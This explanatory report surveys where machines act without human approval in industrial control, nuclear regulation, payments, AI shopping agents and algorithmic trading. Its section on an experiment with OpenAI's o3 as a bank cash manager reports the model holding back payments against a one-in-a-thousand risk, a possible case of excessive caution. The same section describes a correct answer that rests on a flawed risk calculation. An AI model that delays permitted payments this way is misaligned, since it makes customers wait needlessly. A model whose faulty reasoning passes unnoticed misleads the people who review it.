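All the controllers described so far follow equations or logic that an engineer can read. A few owners, however, have given control of equipment to models trained on data or in simulation.

Google removed the operator's sign-off from cooling control in its data centres, where cooling takes a lot of electricity. From 2016 it used a neural network to recommend settings, which staff checked and entered. In August 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that a newer system was changing the settings directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy many combinations of settings would use, and chose the one that would use the least within safety limits. The data centre's control system then checked the choice against its own limits before carrying it out. The AI discarded actions when its confidence was low,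 and staff could return to the ordinary controls at any time.

Google reported savings of about 12% at first and around 30% after about nine months, as the model gathered data. Google had kept the limits narrow, giving up some savings for reliability. Researchers from DeepMind and Google later ran live tests at two other sites with Trane, a maker of building equipment, and in 2022 reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

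#### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-described case in heavy industry is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, run by the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the job with their distributed control system and advanced process control, partly because weather changes kept upsetting the balance, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of staff interviews from Yokogawa, the Japanese control-system maker that supplied the plant's AI.

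It developed the controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns which ones earn a higher score. Experimenting on a real column would have been dangerous, so engineers trained the model in a simulator built from plant data. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura, engineers then examined the model's actions and trained it further if they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

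The model controlled the valves directly only after this. It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. At the old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times. A revised version started in April 2022 after scheduled maintenance, and over the following year it kept working through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and daily changes in feedstock. Steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced that, after this longer trial, ENEOS Materials had agreed to adopt the system officially. Sakura put the system's time in service at more than four years.

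Fixed rules restrict the model's commands, the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stay active, and operators can switch the model off and go back to the DCS. Staff told Yokogawa that the model works within 5% either side of the target level, and that they would like to narrow this to about 2%. They also described building a new model while keeping the current one as a fallback. So engineers appear to approve each version before it takes over, much as they would approve new controller logic, although a learned model is much easier to test than to read.

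During the 35-day run, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The same interviews say that the staff had "no worries at all", but the calls are more informative. The operators were watching and had a working off switch, yet they were unsure whether an unfamiliar action was a mistake or a better idea than their own. They had time to ask because the column was slow, but they would not have had time if the process could go wrong within a minute.

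The evidence comes from the plant's owner and its supplier, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The 40% saving is relative to manual operation, so it doesn't show that the model outperforms good conventional automation, though the failed attempts with the DCS and APC suggest that such automation was not readily available. Four years of routine use is stronger evidence than a short trial, but it covers only two valves on one column.

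#### The Kawasaki refinery

ENEOS, the oil company in the same group, has used AI on larger equipment at its Kawasaki refinery in a separate project with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. ENEOS (2023) reported that a system there has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023. The system uses 363 sensors for its predictions, according to Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*.

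In January 2024 the companies extended the approach to an atmospheric distillation unit, the first large step in refining, which separates crude oil into fractions such as naphtha and diesel. ENEOS (2024) described a system that monitors 24 key factors, with as many as 930 sensors on the unit, and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. It keeps the unit steady when the refinery switches crude oils or changes the processing rate, disturbances that experienced operators used to handle by hand. People still decide which crude to process, but the system makes the resulting valve adjustments without them.

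ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as in regular operation and cites a shortage of experienced operators as one reason for developing them. ENEOS reports better stability and efficiency than under manual control, but its 2024 announcement gives no percentages. It also doesn't state how often operators take over or what limits apply to the AI's commands. The Kawasaki systems control more equipment than the Yokkaichi system, but there is much less public evidence about how they perform.

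#### How far this has spread

Most industrial AI has a smaller role. CISA and ASD's ACSC list established and potential uses such as spotting unusual readings, predicting equipment failures and advising operators. They also say that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. There are few public accounts of learned models moving valves in 2025 and 2026, and most come from companies with little reason to publicise failures, so the true number of such models could be well above or below what the accounts suggest.

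The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A model may also become less accurate as the process drifts from the conditions in its training data. The agencies recommend thresholds at which a plant automatically returns to conventional control, and say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Yokkaichi departs from their general advice to limit AI control without a human in the loop, but it follows most of the rest, with a long trial under human approval, a fallback and a separate safety system. Its controller is also narrow in scope, able to move two valves but not to send email, write programs or choose a new task.

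### Nuclear reactors

US law requires more human control at a nuclear reactor than at a refinery. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually, and its rules forbid a plant's owner to let anyone else manipulate the controls. The main exception is for supervised trainees. The rules define "controls" as equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away.

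Emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor needs no operator approval. If pressure, temperature or neutron levels cross a set limit, the reactor protection system releases the control rods, which stop the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also trigger a shutdown themselves, and they must follow a long procedure to restart the reactor. During normal operation, some reactors have automatic controls that move the rods slightly to keep the coolant at the right temperature, while a licensed operator supervises.

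Existing US nuclear plants may not do load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, confirms that the rules for these plants still exclude it. A gas plant can respond automatically to the signals that the grid operator PJM sends every two seconds, but at a nuclear plant a licensed operator has to make the change.

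In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a set of rules that companies can choose for new reactors instead of the older ones. *Facility licensee requirements*, on eCFR, the official website of US federal regulations, still bars anyone but an operator from manipulating the controls. However, it allows load following, in which a reactor's output changes to match electricity demand, if at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a request that would threaten safe operation: an automatic protection system with stricter limits than usual, an automated control system, or an operator. A reactor could therefore change its output at one machine's request, with only another machine checking that request.

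Part 53 makes a smaller change for equipment that can affect reactor power but is not one of the controls. At existing plants, using this equipment requires an operator's knowledge and consent. Under Part 53, an operator has to be monitoring plant conditions at the time but does not have to consent, and the monitoring requirement does not apply during load following. Some rarer actions still need a person, as a senior or generally licensed operator must approve any emergency departure from the licence conditions and, in most cases, directly supervise fuel loading.

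Under Part 53, "generally licensed" operators can also replace individually licensed ones at plants that can meet the safety criteria in an accident without human action, as Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains. Supporters can point out that a reactor that cools itself after a fault depends less on the person in the control room, but this argument is weaker for accidents the designers missed.

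NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, published in May 2026, goes further. It covers microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks, and would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation in their designs. It would also adjust staffing requirements where operators have less to do. The rule was apparently not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the 2025 executive order behind this overhaul. A broad proposal from September 2026, which may also affect existing plants, would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

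## Which payments move without a person approving them?

Banks move money by changing figures in their records, so a payment can take effect as fast as their computers exchange messages. For most payments, the only person who approves the transaction is the customer, who taps a card or presses "send". Bank employees set the rules that software uses to accept or refuse payments, and they review individual payments mainly when the amount is very large or the software raises an alert.

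Some payments don't have even the customer's sign-off. Subscriptions, direct debits and standing orders run on advance approval that the customer gives once.

### A card purchase

When a customer taps a card to buy a €40 pair of shoes, the terminal sends the details to the shop's bank. That bank passes them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer's software checks that the card is valid and that the account has enough money or credit. A machine learning model usually estimates the chance of fraud from the amount, the place and the customer's past purchases. The software then accepts or declines the payment, and the terminal receives the decision within a second or two. If the issuer's computers are down, the network can accept or decline the payment instead, under rules the issuer approved beforehand.

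Visa alone processed more than 250 billion transactions in the year to September 2025, or about 8,000 a second. When a purchase looks suspicious, the issuer's software often declines it and texts the customer to ask whether it was genuine, so the customer may end up reviewing the alert. The issuer's fraud analysts mostly study patterns across many payments and adjust the rules.

An accepted card payment is fairly easy to undo. The shop's bank usually receives the money a day or more later, and the customer can dispute the charge for months afterwards.

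### Instant transfers

Instant transfers are much harder to undo. The customer enters a recipient and an amount, then confirms with a PIN or fingerprint. The customer's bank checks the balance and looks for signs of fraud, and a central system sends the payment request to the recipient's bank. If that bank's software accepts the request, the central system moves the money between the two banks, and the recipient can spend it immediately. The customer's bank can ask for the money back, but a fraudster may already have moved it elsewhere.

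| System | Time allowed or typical | Maximum per payment | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNow (United States) | About 20 seconds | $10 million | 5 million payments in the second quarter of 2026 |
| SEPA Instant (euro payments) | 10 seconds | No general cap since October 2025 | Roughly a fifth of euro credit transfers in late 2024 |
| Pix (Brazil) | Usually under 10 seconds | Set by each bank; normally 1,000 reais (about $200) at night for individuals | About 64 billion payments in 2024 |
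| UPI (India) | Seconds | 100,000 rupees (about $1,100) for most payments | More than 20 billion payments a month |

FedNow, which the US Federal Reserve opened in 2023, is small but growing quickly. It carried $275 billion in payments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow* (2026). In November 2025 the Fed raised the limit on a single payment from $1 million to $10 million in response to commercial demand, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025). RTP, a private network, carries far more payments. The Richmond Fed counted 128 million in the first quarter of 2026. Their average value was $3,750, compared with about $99,000 on FedNow.

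Instant euro transfers must arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for an employee to examine them. Banks used to compare the names on each transfer with sanctions lists of people and companies they must not pay. For instant euro transfers, European law now requires banks to check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day instead. An employee can then look into a possible match before the customer tries to pay anyone.

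Other rules let banks delay suspicious payments, though almost all other payments go through in seconds. A bank that receives a FedNow payment can accept it but withhold the money while it investigates. Brazilian banks can block a suspicious Pix payment to an individual for up to 72 hours after it arrives, and British banks can delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

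### Large payments between banks

A company usually needs two employees to pay a supplier $20 million. One enters the payment, another releases it, and the bank's software won't send it without both. This is sign-off, although one approval may cover a whole batch. An employee who releases a payroll file with 5,000 salaries may check only the total. Several people can also approve the same mistake, as happened with Citibank's payment errors.

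After a payment is released, the bank's software screens it for sanctions and queues it. Banks settle large payments one by one across their accounts at the central bank. The Federal Reserve's system for this, Fedwire, carried about 210 million payments worth $1.1 quadrillion in 2024, an average of about $5.4 million each. The limit for a single payment is one cent under $10 billion, and a payment is final once the Fed has processed it.

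Banks queue some payments because money at the central bank is costly to hold. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes how a bank's cash managers delay these payments so that they can fund them from money arriving later in the day. Software already makes the simple choices under fixed rules, particularly for small, non-urgent payments. The managers decide how much money to set aside each morning and handle cases the rules don't cover.

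Delayed payments between banks can cause gridlock. Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes A the same amount, but each has only $10 million available, so none of them can pay first. Software in some settlement systems, including the eurozone's T2, looks for such circles and settles all the payments at once, without a person approving the match. Each bank is left with the $10 million it started with.

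### How many payments does a person check?

Central banks don't appear to publish the share of payments that staff stop for review. The FedNow figures, for example, count only settled payments. Banks have their own figures but rarely release them. Most sanctions alerts are false matches, often because an innocent customer's name is similar to one on a list.

The cost of staff time puts a rough limit on the share of payments that people can review. Reviewing one in every 1,000 Visa transactions for five minutes each would take about 21 million hours a year, or more than 11,000 full-time staff. Reviewing one in every 100 Fedwire payments at the same speed would take only about 100 full-time staff. Banks can therefore afford to have people review a meaningful share of the largest payments, but only a tiny share of everyday purchases.

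### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, intruders used valid credentials belonging to Bangladesh Bank, Bangladesh's central bank, to send payment instructions over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use. They asked the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account. The messages passed authentication, so the New York Fed's software treated them as genuine.

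| Payments | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed blocked them after its software flagged some for review |
| 1 | $20 million | The money went towards Sri Lanka, but a bank on the route questioned a misspelt name, and it came back |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached accounts in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos |

Luck played a large part in stopping the 30 payments. The address of the Manila bank branch included the word "Jupiter", which was also in the name of a sanctioned shipping company. The sanctions software reportedly flagged the word, and when staff looked at the payments, they found other reasons for suspicion. The software had no rule against the actual problem, a central bank suddenly sending large sums to private individuals. The misspelling was also caught by luck, by people reading a payment that had already left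 New York.

The four payments to Manila went out quickly, but people then had several days to freeze the money. Friday and Saturday were the weekend in Bangladesh, and a broken printer delayed staff in seeing records of the payments. New York was closed by the time they understood what had happened, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. Requests to freeze the money reached the Manila bank, but it released most of it on the Tuesday. Investigators had recovered about $15 million by the end of 2016.

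Two-person release protects a bank against one dishonest or careless employee. It gives much less protection against an intruder with both employees' credentials, because the software only checks that two accounts have approved the payment. In the Bangladesh Bank case, the checks that worked were at other institutions, which the intruders did not control.

### AI agents that shop

An AI agent that makes purchases could remove the customer's sign-off as well. Payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website, as the introduction to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) points out. Google's solution is a mandate, a digital record of what the user has authorised. The user's cryptographic signature lets a shop or bank check who approved the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

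Under AP2, if the user is present, the agent assembles a basket and the user approves the exact items and price, according to Payments Dive. This is ordinary approval with better records. If the user is away, the agent follows an intent mandate, which sets rules such as a price limit, a time and the features of the item. *Agents of Commerce* gives the example of a user telling an agent to buy a particular model of running shoe as soon as it goes on sale.

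Suppose the mandate allows one pair of that model in size 42, for at most €90, before 20 December. On 12 December the price falls to €85. The agent orders the shoes, software checks the order against the mandate, and the payment goes through while the user is asleep. The software would reject an order at €95, but it would accept an €85 pair in orange even if the user hates orange, because the mandate doesn't mention colour. The mandate is a form of advance approval and, like other advance approval, is less reliable in cases the user didn't think about.

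According to the AP2 specification, the mandates also serve as evidence in a dispute. They could show whether the agent broke its instructions or the user gave poor ones. Google no longer develops the standard alone. According to AP2's project page, further work will take place in groups at FIDO, an industry body for secure logins.

Visa and Mastercard have built similar schemes around tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only under certain conditions. A user registers a card and gives an agent permission to spend within limits, and the network can refuse payments outside those limits. But PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a framework to share that information, according to PYMNTS's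 *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Until it is in use, a card issuer may have trouble telling an agent's mistake from a purchase the customer regrets.

The best-known consumer agents require more user approval than these schemes do. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets its personal agents, called Dots, pay without seeing the user's card number. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The wallet was first available to US Pro subscribers with a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card. Dots can buy only from sites that allow agents, and some retailers ban them.

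Meta's agent, Muse, can shop more widely. In the United States it can pay at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, and elsewhere with a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an analysis of Muse's code found three ways to check out, each with a prompt to allow or deny the payment. In November Muse reached Britain, where Meta's partners include Currys, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet. Meta says that each purchase needs separate approval even if the user has saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

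Both products therefore require a person to approve payment, but the agent chooses what to show that person. GeekRadar notes that the total would still look plausible if the agent ordered the wrong shoe size at the right price. A fingerprint proves that the user approved the order, but not that they read it. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so its requirement that they approve every purchase may be temporary.

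### An AI agent as a bank's cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai tested whether an AI agent could do part of a cash manager's job. They gave OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that newer models have since surpassed, three short written scenarios and asked what it would do. No real money was involved. They ran each scenario ten times in separate sessions.

| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
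|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. There is a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%, with payments due over three periods | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

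The answers barely changed when the researchers scaled the amounts up to billions or replaced "urgent" with words such as "important". When they set the chance of the urgent payment in the first scenario to 0.5%, the model still delayed the small payments in all ten runs, and at 0.1% it did so in seven. Aldasoro and Desai take this as a clear precautionary motive. It could equally be excessive caution, since a manager who held back payments every day for a one-in-a-thousand risk would almost always make customers wait unnecessarily.

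In the second scenario, the model's usual answer was probably a mistake, and Aldasoro and Desai concede that it was not fully optimal. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank can send the $2 payment and still have exactly $10 for the urgent one. If it doesn't arrive, the bank will be short even if it sends only $1. So sending $1 carries the same chance of a shortfall as sending $2, although the shortfall would be $1 smaller.

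The third answer was sound, but the reasoning behind it was not. The bank expects to receive $5 in each of the first two periods, with a 99% chance each time, and has a 90% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the second. The model considered the risk that both incoming payments would fail, and put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%. But one failure is enough to leave the bank short:

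0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8%

That is 40 times the model's figure. Setting aside $5 is still cheaper than setting aside $10, so the error did no harm here. It might have done harm if borrowing had cost more, and a person who checked only the final answer would not have noticed the error.

In a further test, ChatGPT's agent mode opened an online form and answered multiple-choice questions by itself. Some questions described unusual instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human review. That is encouraging, but the possible answers included verifying or flagging the payment, a hint the agent wouldn't get in a real payment queue. The experiments show that the model can give sensible answers to simple problems. They didn't compare it with human cash managers or with the fixed rules that banks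 already use, so they don't show that a bank would gain by using it.

Aldasoro and Desai leave interactions between agents to later research. An International Monetary Fund paper, which Payment Expert (2026) covered in April, warns that agents built on similar models could act in unison and strain the financial system. The first BIS scenario suggests one way this could happen. A single bank that delays its payments protects itself, but if every bank's agent does the same, none of them receives the incoming money it is waiting for.

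### Regulators' positions in 2026

The IMF paper describes payments by AI agents as still experimental, and regulators have mostly been deciding how existing rules apply to them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), among the most active regulators, said in March that it would consider whether agent payments need new or different regulation, a shift from its usual preference for existing rules (Payment Expert, 2026). In July it published the Mills Review, which examined the long-term effects of AI on retail finance (Lewis Silkin, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review recommended that consumers be able to give agents authority that is limited, revocable and verifiable. It also called for a way to identify agents, so that a bank can tell who is acting and for whom.

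These recommendations resemble the mandates that Google and the card networks are building, but British law does not yet reflect them. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect new rules on consent for agent transactions. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

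The FCA followed with guidance in November, reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the AI they use, even if another company built it. They should work out how to recognise a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. The FCA asked each firm to consider whether accepting payments from agents is appropriate and what liabilities it would take on, but did not tell banks to accept or refuse such payments. For now, then, a valid mandate does not guarantee that a bank will pay.

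## Which trades run without a person approving them?

An investor who decides to buy a million shares usually lets software choose when to buy them, in what quantities and at what prices. At some trading firms, software also decides whether to buy at all. People approve the strategy, the program and its limits beforehand, but they almost never approve individual orders.

### From algorithm to settlement

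Suppose a pension fund manager wants to buy 200,000 shares in a large company. A single order of that size would push up the price, so the manager uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones. It might send 1,000 orders of 200 shares over an afternoon, speeding up when trading is heavy. The manager approves the purchase as a whole, and the program sets the size and timing of each order.

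| Step | Usual time | A person's part |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm creates an order | Microseconds to seconds | Chose the program and its settings |
| The broker's software checks it | Often microseconds | Set the limits |
| The exchange's computer matches it with an opposite order | Microseconds, if one is waiting | None |
| A clearing house adds up each firm's trades | By the end of the day | Handles exceptions |
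| Shares and money change hands | One business day later in the US, two in most of Europe | Handles failed deliveries |

The clearing house stands between buyers and sellers. A broker that buys 5 million shares in a company during the day and sells 4.9 million receives only the remaining 100,000. The delay before settlement gives staff some time to find mistakes, but it doesn't give the broker a right to withdraw from a trade. Exchange staff can cancel a trade only under narrow rules, mainly when the price was obviously wrong.

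High-frequency trading firms use software instead of a fund manager to choose their trades. The software posts offers to buy and sell and changes them many times a second, and the firm aims to earn a small margin on each trade. Traders supervise the firm's total positions and losses on a screen but do not approve individual orders.

People still approve some trades. Small investors approve their own orders when they tap "buy", and dealers negotiate many corporate bonds and large blocks of shares by phone or chat.

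### How much trading is algorithmic?

The answer depends heavily on the definition of algorithmic trading. The EU's main law on securities trading, MiFID II, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. This covers both high-frequency trading and a pension fund's computer-executed purchase, but many estimates count only one of them.

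Most of the public estimates are several years old. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, measured high-frequency trading in 2013. Staff at the CFTC, which regulates US futures, studied orders from 2012 to 2014. A group of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements estimated the use of execution algorithms in currency trading in 2020.

| Market | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
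| EU shares | 24% of value | Trades by firms whose main business is high-frequency trading |
| EU shares | 43% of value | Trades by any firm that changes or cancels its orders very quickly |
| US shares | Roughly half of volume | High-frequency trading, in analysts' estimates |
| US currency futures | Nearly 80% of volume | Trades with an automated order on at least one side |
| US agricultural futures | Nearly 40% of volume | The same |
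| Currencies for immediate delivery | 10–20% of volume | Execution algorithms only |

ESMA's two figures come from the same trades in the same month. The currency futures figure means that people entered both orders in only about a fifth of trading. The last row leaves out the banks and trading firms whose own software sets currency prices. All of these figures probably understate software's role today.

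### The checks that replace sign-off

Since nobody approves each order, software has to reject the bad ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders above a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong.

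The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that the rule covers every order, whether a trader types it or a computer generates it. A floor broker who takes an order by phone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand may also check it by hand. If any electronic system helps execute the trade, the broker must use automated checks.

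People still choose the limits. The SEC staff let brokers use their business judgement to set the amounts, but a broker should be able to justify them and has to keep reviewing whether they are still appropriate. Only the broker may change a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker's chief executive certifies once a year that the controls comply with the rule, and that one certification may cover billions of orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the body that supervises US brokers, also cites a requirement that people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register.

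MiFID II's technical standards are more specific. They require trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. A designated person must authorise each algorithm before the firm uses it. The firm must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches the cap, the system switches it off until a member of staff turns it back on. This manual restart is similar to the reset after an automatic shutdown at a chemical plant.

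Firms in the EU also need a kill switch, which immediately cancels all their unexecuted orders. It can't reverse trades that have already happened, so a firm may stop a faulty program and still own billions of euros' worth of shares it doesn't want. Someone has to decide to use it, too. The EU standards require alerts within five seconds of a problem, which is a long time for a trading program.

Since 2013, US exchanges have kept each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Unless it is nearly closing time, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took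 effect on four days in March 2020.

These trading halts don't need a person's approval, and they can cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. The funds were hard to value because so much trading was interrupted.

### One order, two limits

Suppose a share has averaged $50 over the past five minutes, so its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. A burst of buying has just pushed the price up. A customer's program wants to buy 20,000 shares at up to $53 each. The broker has set the customer's credit limit at $10 million, and earlier orders have used $9.2 million of it.

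| What happens | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program orders 20,000 shares | 20,000 × $53 = $1,060,000, but only $800,000 of credit is left | The broker's software rejects the order |
| It tries again with 15,000 | 15,000 × $53 = $795,000 | The order goes to the exchange |
| The exchange checks the price | $53 is above the band's upper limit of $52.50 | The exchange lowers the order's maximum price to $52.50 |
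| Someone is offering 9,000 shares at $52.40 | 9,000 × $52.40 = $471,600 | The program buys them |
| 6,000 shares are left to buy | The highest bid is now $52.50, at the edge of the band | If no seller appears within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes |

Apart from the final wait, all of this could happen in well under a second. A credit manager set the $10 million limit and regulators approved the 5% limit, probably long before. The two limits reduced the size of the purchase and the price, but a bad purchase within them would still have gone through. As the program's second attempt shows, software can get around a limit on single orders by sending many smaller ones, so the broker also has to track the total.

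### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

The joint report by the SEC and the CFTC describes how, under this setting, the program's own sales could lead it to sell faster. If other traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program aims to sell about 9,000. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts it sold and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program responded to the higher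 volume by selling faster.

The futures fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in them for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Trading in many individual shares was still disrupted because trading firms had switched off their software or withdrawn their offers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, but most prices had recovered by 3 pm. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values.

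The CME disputed the emphasis on the fund's sale, arguing that the sale made up less than 9% of the volume while it was running and that more than half of it took place as the market was rising again. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose program had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, and the CFTC held that the false orders had contributed to the crash. But the program had also run on many days without a crash, and it was off before the steepest part of the fall. The researchers Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later examined the order records and considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They gave more importance to the fund's sale, which was carried out dangerously in an already fragile market.

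That is the most convincing account, though much of it depends on the state of the market that day. Someone at the fund company approved the sale and its 9% setting, but without a minimum price. The exchange, not the seller, imposed the five-second pause, which did more good than a supervisor could have done in that time. Rule 15c3-5, adopted that November, would not have applied to the sale because it doesn't cover futures.

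### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using years before, and the new software reused the setting that switched that function on. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

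When the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and started the old function. The function didn't track whether those orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more to the exchanges. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 different shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

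Staff were looking for the fault throughout, and in doing so they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running the old function too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any software that could block orders, so a person had to notice the breach on a screen and act. By the end, the positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

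Knight's staff were on the loop, with the authority to stop the system and 45 minutes to do it, but they didn't understand the fault and had no plan for stopping trading before they found it. At the average rate that morning, even an alert after five seconds would have come after about 7,400 trades. A working automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone understanding the fault, as long as nobody could click past it, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 with warnings about a mistaken basket of shares.

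### How many AI systems decide alone?

Knight's software followed fixed rules, like much of the software that trades today. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey with the FCA, covers systems that learn from data. The 118 responding firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning they made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

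The 2% is a share of AI uses of every kind, including fraud detection and customer service, so it doesn't show what share of trades people approve. The survey counted each use once, though a single use could send a million orders a day. The survey also left out trading programs that contain no AI.

The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026 and includes questions about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered those questions, and 80% had deployed agents.

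| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. The 2% here represents about two firms and is not comparable with the 2024 figure, which is 2% of AI uses. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

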